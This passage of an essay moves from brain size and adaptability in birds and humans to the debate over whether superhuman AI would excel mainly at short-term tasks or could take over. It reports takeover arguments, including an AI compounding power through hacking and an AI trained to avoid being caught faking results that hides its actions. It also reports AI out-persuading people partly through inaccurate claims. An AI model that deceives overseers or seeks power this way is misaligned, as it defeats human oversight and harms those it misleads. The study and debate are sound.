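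Sol and colleagues also found signs that larger brains helped by making birds more inventive. Biologists estimate inventiveness by counting published reports of new behaviour, such as British tits learning to open milk bottles. *Behavioral innovation promotes alien bird invasions* reports that, among 247 introduced species, the more inventive ones established themselves more often, which supports the idea. Chance alone would produce a link that strong about twice in a thousand tests.

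Results for other animals are mostly similar. *Smart Moves*, a study of introduced amphibians and reptiles, found that larger-brained species did better in six of seven regions of the world. In the seventh, Australasia, smaller-brained species did better, perhaps because food is scarce there and a large brain needs a lot of energy.

*Patterns and Factors Influencing Parrot (Order: Psittaciformes) Success* found no sign that brain size affected which parrots began breeding in the United States. The only factor that clearly mattered was how long ago people had introduced the species. But parrots all have large brains for birds, so an effect of brain size would be harder to detect among them, and the model was cursory by the paper's own description.

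All these animals faced one sudden, lasting change, and those that survived the first months could get to know their new home. This is a different test from living in conditions that keep varying.

### Birds in variable climates

Sayol, Maspons and colleagues (2016) found in *Environmental variation and the evolution of large brains in birds* that, among birds that stay in one region all year, those in more variable places had larger brains. They measured the brain cavities of 4,744 museum specimens from 1,217 species and used 15 years of satellite images to estimate how much plant growth and snow cover varied where each species lives.

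The effect was small. Body size explains most of the variation in brain size, and the environmental measures explained only about 4 per cent. They explained more in some groups, including woodpeckers and their relatives (19 per cent) and owls (44 per cent). Some of the environmental variation was also predictable, such as the return of winter each year. The evidence on unpredictability comes from year-to-year changes in plant growth, which were also associated with larger brains.

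Migratory birds showed no such link, presumably because they leave before winter and so don't have to cope with it. Species that flew farther had smaller brains, perhaps because long flights leave less energy for the brain.

Fristoe and colleagues tested more directly whether larger brains help birds cope, which the evidence above does not show. They used the North American Breeding Bird Survey, in which volunteers have counted birds along set roadside routes every year since 1966. From the counts since 1985, they estimated how much the numbers of 126 species fluctuated from year to year, after allowing for long-term trends and differences between observers.

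Large-brained species had fairly steady populations everywhere. Small-brained species had less steady populations in places with more variable climates, so the gap between the two grew with variability. This fits the view that unpredictability widens the advantage of a smarter strategist. Long-lived species, by contrast, had steadier populations than short-lived ones only in the mildest, most predictable climates.

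This evidence has weaknesses. The full model, which also included traits such as migration, explained only 22 per cent of the differences between species. Crowding can also make a population rise and fall. Fristoe and colleagues could account for it in only 27 species, and the result for those species was borderline.

Variable climates may not have caused large brains to evolve. Fristoe and colleagues reconstructed which came first across 1,288 species that don't migrate. Large brains were no more likely to evolve in variable habitats than in stable ones, but species that already had large brains were more likely to move into variable habitats, or to survive where the climate became more variable. Parrots and hornbills, for example, seem to have evolved their large brains in stable climates. Sayol and colleagues' earlier reconstruction suggested that variable habitats came first, although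 they couldn't rule out that large brains did.

The order matters for explaining why brains grew, but either way a large brain is more useful where conditions vary. However, when Fristoe and colleagues counted only the top quarter of brain sizes as large and only the most variable tenth of habitats as variable, they could no longer detect an advantage. Brain size beyond a moderately large level may add little, or too few species may have been left to show a difference.

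### A small brain and a large gut

Grouse have some of the smallest brains of any birds relative to their body size, yet they live through some of the harshest and least predictable winters on Earth. In *Alternative ecological strategies lead to avian brain size bimodality in variable habitats*, Fristoe and Botero (2019) asked whether such birds were exceptions. They compared the brains of 1,280 resident species in six climate zones with those of 10,000 random samples of species for each zone.

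In the zones with the most variable temperatures, birds with very large or very small brains were more common than expected by chance, and those with medium-sized brains were almost absent. Among migratory species that breed in the same places, brain sizes followed a bell curve. This suggests that birds have two workable ways to survive winter there and that a compromise between them does badly.

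Birds that live where winters are harsh and unpredictable tend to survive in one of two ways. The more common way is to have a large brain and use it, for example by storing food in autumn or changing how they forage. The other is to need less flexibility. Small-brained birds in these places have large bodies, which hold heat and fat, and they eat buds, twigs and conifer needles, which are available all year. Digesting such food takes a large gut, and a bird can't easily support both a large gut and a large brain because both use a lot of energy. These small-brained birds also have many young, so their numbers recover after a deadly winter. Similarly, an investor who can't forecast returns may do well by dividing money equally among the available investments.

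This complicates the widening view, which holds that a more capable competitor recovers faster from setbacks. In the earlier example, the small-brained species recovers from losing half its population in under three ordinary years, while the large-brained one needs more than seven. *Slowly but Surely*, a recent study of primates, describes a similar trade-off. Large-brained primates begin breeding later, so their young are exposed to danger for longer, yet more of them survive to adulthood. Even so, their populations can't grow as fast as those of smaller-brained species.

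How much a larger brain helps also depends on the type of change. *Coevolution of relative brain size and life expectancy in parrots* found that larger-brained parrots live longer, which fits the cognitive buffer hypothesis. But longer-lived parrots are more likely to be threatened with extinction. Finding a new way to feed may not help a bird much when people cut down its forest, and a species that breeds slowly has trouble replacing its losses.

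Some biologists doubt that variable conditions favour large brains. *Geographic Variation in Organ Size in a Toad (Duttaphrynus melanostictus)* contrasts the cognitive buffer hypothesis with the *expensive-brain* view that animals that go short of energy in fluctuating environments end up with smaller brains. In 2010 Janneke van Woerden and colleagues found this pattern in lemurs and lorises, where species with larger seasonal changes in food had smaller brains.

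In Old World monkeys and apes, her team later found no overall link between brain size and how seasonal the habitat was. But the larger-brained species kept their energy intake steadier than their habitats would suggest. Both views may be right, with the difficulty of feeding a large brain in a seasonal habitat roughly cancelled out in this group by the brain's help in finding food.

### What brain size can't show

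All of these studies use brain size as a stand-in for intelligence, and it may be a poor one. *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods*, a recent study of octopuses, squid and their relatives, cites experiments that tested self-control in mammals and birds. Absolute brain size predicted a species' performance, but brain size relative to body size, which the bird studies use, was not a strong predictor.

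The link between brain size and variable climates could also have another cause. In *Sociality, ecology and developmental constraints predict variation in brain size across birds*, Hardie and Cooney (2022) found that brain size across 1,886 species depended strongly on how chicks develop and how the species feeds. Related species also tend to have similar brains, so ten species of parrot are not ten independent tests. Biologists correct for this with family trees, but the correction depends on the trees being accurate.

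The environment of any large-brained animal can also be called "variable" if the word is used loosely enough. Spider monkeys have larger brains for their size than howler monkeys, and *An intraspecific appraisal of the social intelligence hypothesis* relates this to their diets, because spider monkeys eat ripe fruit, which is hard to predict, while howler monkeys eat leaves, which are everywhere. Parrots and hornbills in stable climates also have to track fruiting trees. Fristoe and colleagues warn against treating all such challenges as the same. Remembering where a tree is and surviving a freak storm may require quite different abilities.

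Comparing individuals of the same species avoids some of these problems. *Predation risk in relation to brain size in alternative prey* reports on 486 small birds in Finland over two winters. The birds that pygmy owls caught had smaller skulls than those that escaped, but only where the risk from owls was high. However, birds with small heads were more common in poor habitats, so they may have been in worse condition for other reasons.

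### Changing the rules halfway through

In *Adaptability to changing task contexts*, LePine, Colquitt and Erez (2000) gave 73 students 75 decision problems in a computer simulation, and changed the rules for a correct decision without warning after the 25th and 50th problems. Students with higher cognitive ability did better from the start, and ability mattered more after the changes.

Students who scored low on conscientiousness also did better after the changes, which the researchers had not expected. The traits that held people back were orderliness, dutifulness and deliberation, so the more conscientious students may have been slower to give up rules that no longer worked.

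LePine later extended the work to 73 teams in *Team adaptation and postchange performance*. Members' ability made no detectable difference until the task changed. After that, teams with more able members did better, apparently partly because they were better at reorganising who did what.

Both samples were small. If 73 people show a correlation of 0.3 between ability and performance, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.08 to 0.5. The studies therefore suggest that ability matters more after a change, but they are weaker evidence of how much more.

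Lang and Bliese reached a less flattering result in 2009, in *General mental ability and two types of adaptation to unforeseen change*. They separated the immediate loss when a task changes from the relearning that follows. If the task changes at time $T$, a simple model of this kind gives a person's performance at time $t$ as

$$y_t = a + b\,t + c\,D_t + d\,(t-T)\,D_t,$$

where $D_t$ is 0 before the change and 1 after it. Here $a$ is the starting level and $b$ the rate of learning. The sudden jump or fall at the change is $c$, and $d$ shows whether the person then learns faster or slower than before. In Lang and Bliese's experiment, which used a complex decision task, abler people suffered a larger immediate loss. There was no evidence that ability affected relearning.

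Someone who has mastered the old rules has more to lose when those rules stop working, so a larger drop in performance doesn't mean ability is a handicap. If an able person scores 80 and a less able one 60, and both fall to 40 after the change, the able person has lost twice as much but is no worse off than the other.

Both sets of results could be true of the same people. Suppose an able student's lead over a weaker one grows by 0.4 points with each problem and reaches 10 points by the 25th. The rules then change, which cuts the lead to 4 points, and it grows at the same rate to 14 points by the 50th. The able student lost 6 points more than the weaker one when the rules changed. But the lead averaged 5 points before the change and 9 points after it, so ability also mattered more afterwards.

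In this example, the able student's lead depends on how often the rules change. If every change reduced the lead by the same 6 points, changes more frequent than every 15 problems would gradually eliminate it. In the experiments with both students and teams, people had time to work out what had changed, so the results don't show who would do better if the rules changed with every problem.

How well people adapt depends on more than ability. *General Mental Ability and Goal Type as Antecedents of Recurrent Adaptive Task Performance* proposes that the benefit of ability depends on the kind of goal people are pursuing, and may change as they get used to surprises. Instructions that take no extra ability to follow can also help. In the two experiments in *Cognitive Control Strategies and Adaptive Performance in a Complex Work Task*, with 66 and 105 people, the rules of an air traffic control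 simulation changed. People told to forget the old rules coped better than people told to remember them. So did people told simply to learn the new task, a group included in only one of the experiments.

### Farmers and new seeds

The economist Theodore Schultz made a similar argument about schooling in 1975. Where farming has hardly changed for generations, he argued, farmers have already found good methods by trial and error, so schooling adds little. When a new crop or a change in prices makes the old methods wrong, farmers have to notice the change and rearrange their work. Schultz called this the ability to deal with *disequilibria* and thought schooling improved it.

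For example, suppose an unschooled farmer who plants a new seed loses 20 per cent of the possible profit in the first season by treating it wrongly, 10 per cent in the second, 6.7 per cent in the third, and so on. If schooling is worth one season's experience, a schooled farmer loses 10 per cent in the first season and 6.7 per cent in the second. The schooled farmer's lead shrinks from 10 percentage points in the first season to 0.2 in the tenth. The lead averages 1.8 points if a new seed arrives every ten seasons and 6.7 points if one arrives every two.

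In 1996, Andrew Foster and Mark Rosenzweig tested Schultz's idea on India's Green Revolution, in which high-yielding varieties of wheat and rice spread from the mid-1960s. The new varieties suited some areas much better than others, so farming changed faster in those areas. Using surveys of rural households from around 1970 and the early 1980s, they found that returns to primary schooling rose, and rose most where technology was advancing fastest. Families responded to the higher returns by sending their children to school more.

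This is good evidence that change can make ability more valuable outside a laboratory. But it concerns primary schooling, which gave farmers basic skills such as reading, so we can infer little from it about the value of exceptional intelligence. Farmers could also study this surprise, because they saw the results of their last attempt at every harvest. The monsoon was unpredictable both before and after the new seeds arrived, and nothing in the result suggests that schooled farmers could forecast it any better.

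Farmers could also learn from one another. In a 1995 study of the same period, Foster and Rosenzweig found that farmers earned more from the new seeds as they gained experience and as their neighbours did. In the example above, suppose an unschooled farmer first watched a neighbour for a season and learned as much as from a season of their own. That farmer would lose 10 per cent in the first season instead of 20, no more than a schooled farmer who had nobody to watch.

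## Whether superhuman AI would be strongest at short-term tasks

*AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (Barak and Edelman, 2022) argues that intelligence adds less to long-range strategy than to work that people can judge quickly. Farmers who try a new seed see the result at the next harvest, but the head of a company may wait ten years to find out whether a strategy was right. If this argument is right, a superhuman AI would be an outstanding engineer but might lead a company little better than a person could.

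### How foresight fades

Barak and Edelman call a goal short-term if people can judge the result on its own merits, as they can with a bridge design or a piece of software. A plan to raise a company's value over the next decade is long-term, because nobody can judge it with confidence until someone has carried it out. Their argument runs as follows:

1. The further ahead anyone forecasts a complicated situation, the larger the error.
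2. Past some horizon, the most sophisticated forecast is no better than a simple rule, such as expecting the usual weather for the season.
3. Extra intelligence therefore adds little to plans that reach beyond that horizon.
4. People will have powerful AI tools for short-term work, so an AI with long-term plans would have to beat people who use those tools.
5. Its only special strength would be long-range strategy, where extra intelligence helps least.

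A simple model illustrates the first three steps. Two forecasters start with errors of 1 and 10 per cent of the largest possible error. Small errors double every day, and growth slows as errors approach the maximum.

| Days ahead | Better forecaster's error | Weaker forecaster's error | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10% | 9 |
| 3 | 7% | 47% | 40 |
| 5 | 24% | 78% | 54 |
| 7 | 56% | 93% | 37 |
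| 10 | 91% | 99% | 8 |
| 14 | 99% | 100% | less than 1 |

The better forecaster's lead is greatest about five days ahead and is almost gone after two weeks. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, whom Barak and Edelman quote, similarly advises forecasters to skip questions that are easy or hopeless and work on those in between, where effort helps most.

AI Impacts accepts part of this but objects that time alone is the wrong measure, because some systems are much more chaotic than others. Astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead, while nobody can predict a pinball's path more than a few seconds ahead. It also argues that making the best possible long-range forecast still takes skill, because good rules of thumb are hard to find and to use well, but that each extra bit of intelligence helps less at long range.

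A reader who commented on the essay questioned its division of jobs. Scientists also pursue long research programmes. The mathematician Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem about three-dimensional shapes, and Grigori Perelman completed the proof about twenty years later. But many company heads think mainly about the next quarter, and many politicians about the next election.

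### An AI in charge, or an AI giving advice

Barak and Edelman imagine two companies. In one, a human chief executive works with AI engineers and advisers. An adviser might recommend selling a product at a loss to gain market share, and the executive can check later whether market share rose. In the other, an AI is the chief executive. It follows a strategy that nobody can explain briefly and that works only if the company sticks with it for years.

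Barak and Edelman compare such a strategy to a chess program's queen sacrifice. The sacrifice is correct because the program has an answer to every reply, but the only full explanation may be an enormous tree of moves. Chess programs can rely on such trees because the rules never change. They argue that too many unforeseen things happen in business for a plan with thousands of branches to be very useful. They also doubt that a sensible board would trust an AI it couldn't check.

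The comparison rules out an AI executive that relies on long-range prediction, but not one that makes a rough plan and revises it every day in response to what happens, much as a controller steadies a chaotic machine. Such an AI would not need to see further ahead than a human executive if it noticed problems sooner and chose better responses. A human executive with AI advisers could do much the same, but only as fast as one person can read advice and make decisions.

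Other commenters thought that even a small advantage would put AI in charge, because if companies run by AI did slightly better, competition would push the rest to copy them. One commenter objected that people would trust a human-led team more, and that trust is valuable to anyone who needs allies, customers or investors.

Barak and Edelman also appeal to history. Since the scientific revolution, the world's economy has grown about 10,000-fold and the distances that astronomers can measure have grown a trillion-fold, while human brains have stayed much the same. They conclude that individual intelligence was not what held humanity back. But if brains hardly changed over that period, the record can't show what better brains would have added to the gains from better tools and more knowledge.

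### Test scores of Swedish leaders

As evidence, Barak and Edelman cite tests that Swedish men took when they entered the army. The economist Ernesto Dal Bó and colleagues had matched the men's scores with their later jobs. The scores run from 1 to 9, with an average of about 5 and a standard deviation of about 2.

| Occupation | Average score | Average yearly earnings (kronor) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 7.4 | 640,000 |
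| Economists | 7.0 | 530,000 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 568,000 |
| Heads of firms with 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 1,926,000 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 802,000 |
| Heads of firms with 25 to 249 employees | 6.2 | 1,046,000 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 679,000 |
| Heads of firms with 10 to 24 employees | 5.8 | 675,000 |

Doctors scored higher than the heads of large firms, who earned three times as much. Barak and Edelman argue that if quick processing of information were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1 per cent of scorers. The average score for heads of large firms would put a man only in about the top 20 per cent.

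The same table also contains evidence against their reading. Among heads of firms, the average score rises from 5.8 to 6.7 as the firms get larger. Larger firms involve more people, which Barak and Edelman treat as a sign of longer-range decisions, so by their argument the scores should not rise. Doctors may also score highly because medical schools admit people with good grades, whether or not the work needs so much intelligence.

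AI Impacts offers another explanation. If companies also want other qualities in a leader, such as charisma, they will often pass over the cleverest candidate. Suppose companies choose the best 1 man in 1,000, and intelligence test scores correlate at 0.25 with success as a leader. The chosen men would then score about 0.84 standard deviations above average, almost exactly the figure for the heads of large firms. Each extra standard deviation of intelligence would still raise a leader's expected performance by a quarter of a standard deviation.

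Other research on Swedish executives supports this. *Are CEOs Born Leaders?* (2018), by Renée Adams, Matti Keloharju and Samuli Knüpfer, found that the typical head of a large company was in the top 17 per cent for cognitive ability but in the top 5 per cent for a combination of cognitive ability, other personal traits and height. An AI might combine high intelligence with persuasiveness, so it might not face the same trade-off.

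None of these men was far more intelligent than every other human, so we can't tell from the scores whether an AI with that much of an advantage in intelligence would gain a little or a lot from it.

### Growing stronger without a long plan

Several commenters argued that an AI could become powerful without a long plan. If it were far better than people at hacking and engineering, it could gain money, computers and better technology, using each gain to make the next one easier. One commenter added that chaos theory applies to systems whose motion stays within bounds, while economies and technology have kept growing for centuries. Someone who can't predict what will happen in twenty years can still reasonably expect more resources to be useful then.

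In the discussion, Barak replied that a simple rule is enough to forecast the predictable part of the future and that the rest is noise. This is a good answer to the claim that an AI could foresee more, but it doesn't address the claim that an AI could accumulate more, which requires only good work in the present.

Small gains compound, so an AI that improves its position by 1 per cent in each cycle of work will be about twelve times as strong after 250 cycles ($1.01^{250} \approx 12$). Luck can outweigh this improvement for a while. If a rival makes no average gain and both sides' results vary by 10 percentage points per cycle, the AI has a 64 per cent chance of being ahead after 25 cycles, 87 per cent after 250 and 99 per cent after 1,000. As in poker, a small edge takes many rounds to produce a reliable lead, but the AI doesn't need to plan beyond the next round.

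But gains compound only if the winner can reinvest them, and the Medallion fund mostly can't. A rival with equally good short-term tools would compound its gains at the same rate, so the AI's relative lead wouldn't grow. Barak and Edelman expect people to have such tools, and think it may even be possible to extract the useful short-term parts of a dangerous long-term AI.

Commenters replied that people may find it hard to tell short-term tools what they want. Barak thought this wouldn't matter for hacking, which is defined well enough that anyone can check whether a break-in worked. It is much harder to check whether a laboratory is safe from every possible accident, or whether a business is healthy.

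Barak and Edelman also argue that AI trained on short tasks would reliably acquire long-term goals only if such goals helped it perform those tasks. Critics suggested ways this could happen. For instance, if companies punish an AI whenever they later discover that it faked good results, they may end up favouring AIs that care about never being caught. Such an AI could be dangerous even if it were only ordinarily good at long-range planning, because it could use its superhuman short-term skills to hide what it was doing.

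### When short forecasts can replace long ones

Someone who can keep changing course needs less foresight. Millner and Heyen (2021), in *Prediction*, asked how valuable long-range forecasts are to people in this position. Their model, which their working paper Millner and Heyen (2018) sets out in detail, has a decision-maker who chooses a number $X$ each period and wants it to match changing conditions $\theta$. The loss in each period is

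$$\tfrac{1}{2}(X_{\text{new}} - \theta)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha\,(X_{\text{new}} - X_{\text{old}})^2.$$

The first term is the penalty for being badly adapted, and the second is the penalty for changing. Because the second grows with the square of the change, splitting a large adjustment into two smaller ones reduces the total penalty. A decision-maker who knows conditions will change therefore has a reason to start adjusting early, which gives long-range forecasts some value.

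The best choice is a weighted average of the old $X$ and the expected conditions in the current period and every future one. The following weights come from the paper's formula, assuming that each period matters 5 per cent less than the one before.

| Cost of adjustment, $\alpha$ | Weight on staying put | Weight on present conditions | Weight on the next four periods | Weight on everything later |
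|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8% | 84% | 7% | less than 0.1% |
| 1 | 39% | 39% | 22% | 0.4% |
| 3 | 58% | 19% | 21% | 2% |

Millner and Heyen regard an $\alpha$ of 3 as fairly large, because the decision-maker then follows less than 10 per cent of the variation in conditions. Even at that value, expectations about conditions five or more periods ahead have almost no influence on the best choice. The decision-maker will also receive a new short-range forecast before each later period. Millner and Heyen conclude that it is often more valuable to be able to predict the short run than the long run, even when adjustment is costly and the distant future is very uncertain.

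The result doesn't apply to decisions that people can't revise. The American Economic Association's summary, *Flexible decision-making and short-term forecasts* (2021), gives the example of a farmer who must choose a crop at the start of the season and can't change it if the weather turns bad. A town adapting to climate change can often revise its plans, so it may manage without an accurate local forecast for 2070.

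In the dispute about AI, the model supports Barak and Edelman's view that skill at very long forecasts may be worth little. But it also supports the other side, because it implies that an AI could run a long project well by making excellent short forecasts and adjusting quickly. Limited foresight therefore need not keep an AI from leading. The model leaves out rivals, though. Its conditions change on their own, whereas a competitor might change them because the decision-maker had just adapted.

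### Forecasting world events

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a prediction that can test part of this dispute. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially if the people worked in teams with simple automated tools. They think such events involve a lot of chance and that people already forecast them nearly as accurately as possible.

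Some people are much better than others at forecasting events months ahead. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) describes a tournament that Tetlock helped to run, with questions such as whether Robert Mugabe would lose power in Zimbabwe by a certain date. The tournament measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is based on the squared error of each probability. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.5. At the end of the first year, the best participants, known as superforecasters, scored 0.25 and the others 0.37. The superforecasters were also more accurate 300 days ahead than the others were 100 days ahead.

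Over longer periods, the differences seem to disappear. In an earlier study, Tetlock found that experts' long-range political forecasts were no better than those of untrained newspaper readers. Flahavan recounts in *AI Forecasting is Quietly Reaching Human Expert Level* that the most confident pundits did worst. Together, the two results resemble the pattern in the table of two forecasters, where skill matters most over medium time spans.

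Chance may not be the only reason people find long-term forecasting hard. People learn to forecast by seeing how their forecasts turn out. Weather forecasters see this the next day, but *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* points out that intelligence analysts often never do. It argues that even if prediction has limits, humans may be far from them. An AI could practise on many thousands of past questions, as long as its training data didn't include the answers.

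An AI could not get better indefinitely just by improving its own program. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2015) identifies four things that determine how well a reasoner predicts: how accurately it calculates, how fast it calculates, its starting assumptions and its data. A reasoner can't do better than calculate perfectly, its hardware limits its speed, and it can't find better starting assumptions without evidence. Once it reaches these limits, it needs new hardware or data from the outside world to improve. The argument for a limit is sound, but it doesn't show how far above human ability that limit is. The limit matters most for long-range forecasts, because evidence about what happens in ten years takes ten years to collect.

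In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that superforecasters were still ahead of the best language models on ForecastBench, its continuing test. Scores run from 0 to 1, where lower is better, and always saying 50 per cent scores 0.25. After adjustment for question difficulty, superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best model 0.101. The institute estimated from the trend that models would catch up around November 2026, though plausibly anywhere from December 2025 to January 2028.

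*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, describes their predictions about forecasting and persuasion as already false or soon to be. To disprove the forecasting prediction, models would have to forecast much better than trained human teams. If models matched superforecasters but never surpassed them, Narayanan and Kapoor would be right that people were already near the limit.

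### Persuading people

Barak and Edelman were also sceptical that AI would be much better than people at manipulation. They wrote that anyone who has tried to talk a child out of a toy knows how little an advantage in intelligence can help. Commenters replied that people are much better than dogs at getting a bone away from a dog, for example by offering it something it wants more.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested the question directly in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, using 18,978 conversations involving 6,923 people. In the main experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with a human or an AI, and then rated their agreement again. A comparison group chatted about something unrelated.

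| Human persuaders | Average shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and could win cash prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, Hackenburg and colleagues let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

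The AI seems to have won by supplying more information rather than by using a subtler strategy. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write about as briefly and slowly as a debater, the number of checkable claims in its conversations fell from about 37 to 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters. Across all the groups, persuasion rose with the number of claims, and inaccurate claims seemed to persuade about as well as accurate ones.

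The AI also persuaded people to give more money than human canvassers did. People could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with an unrelated chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

These lasting effects were much smaller. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversations about policy. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The AI's lead had shrunk from 5.6 points to 1.5. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to give.

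This fits Barak and Edelman's claim that AI's advantage is greatest in the short term, although it contradicts their scepticism about persuasion. A campaign could counter the decay by having the AI talk to people again shortly before an election, but it would have to reach them, and people who weren't being paid for a survey might not want to chat for 15 minutes.

The experiment doesn't settle Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction either, because they were writing about persuading people to act against their own interests, and giving a few pence to a respected charity is hardly against anyone's interests. Trying to persuade people to hand over their savings would be a better test, but no researcher could ethically run it.

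### Longer tasks

In 2025 METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, introduced the *time horizon*, the length of task at which an AI succeeds half the time. METR measures length by how long the task takes a skilled person. The best model at the time had a horizon of about an hour, and horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. They have since become much longer.

A time horizon of eight hours refers to tasks that would take a person about eight hours, as repairing a large program might. It doesn't mean that the AI works for eight hours or can foresee what will happen eight hours from now. Most of METR's original tasks involved software. A computer could score the results automatically, little changed unless the AI changed it, and no rival was working against the AI.

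An AI can extend its time horizon just by making fewer mistakes. Suppose each one-minute step of a task has a 1.15 per cent chance of ruining it. The AI then has an even chance of finishing 60 steps, and halving the failure rate doubles this to 120. Reducing errors helps much less in forecasting a chaotic system. On Heninger's pinball table, halving the starting error extends the forecast by less than half a bounce. Better short-term work can therefore make much longer projects possible if they depend on doing many steps correctly and not on predicting a chaotic system.

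Barak and Edelman also expected long projects to be hard to learn. In *reinforcement learning*, an AI tries different actions and learns from rewards. If each action has a 5 per cent chance of leading to a dead end, the AI reaches the reward in 60 per cent of attempts that need ten actions, but in only 0.6 per cent of those that need a hundred. When they wrote, the method had achieved little outside games. Companies have since used it widely to train models for programming, where automatic tests can check the work often.

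Early results on open-ended research fit their argument. In late 2024, METR gave AI agents and human experts seven machine-learning research problems. With two hours, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher, and with 32 hours in total they scored twice as high as the best agent. But those models had much shorter time horizons than later ones, so the experts' lead may have reflected the state of AI in 2024 more than a lasting limit.

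Running a business is closer to what Barak and Edelman had in mind. In early 2025 the company Andon Labs published Vending-Bench, a simulation in which an AI starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for months, ordering stock and setting prices. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with an average of about $2,200, compared with $844 for the one person who tried it. But it lost money in its worst run, and every model had runs that went badly wrong, for instance because the model misunderstood when a delivery would arrive. The individual decisions were easy, so the models failed because they lost track of the situation and didn't recover, not because the future was unpredictable.

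Andon Labs released a harder version in November 2025, with suppliers who might overcharge or go out of business. The best model at the time ended a simulated year with about $5,500, while Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could make around $63,000. If the estimate is roughly right, unpredictability was not what held the models back, and a more capable AI could have done far better. Such a lead would be harder to keep in a real market, where competitors could copy a successful strategy or undercut the AI's prices.
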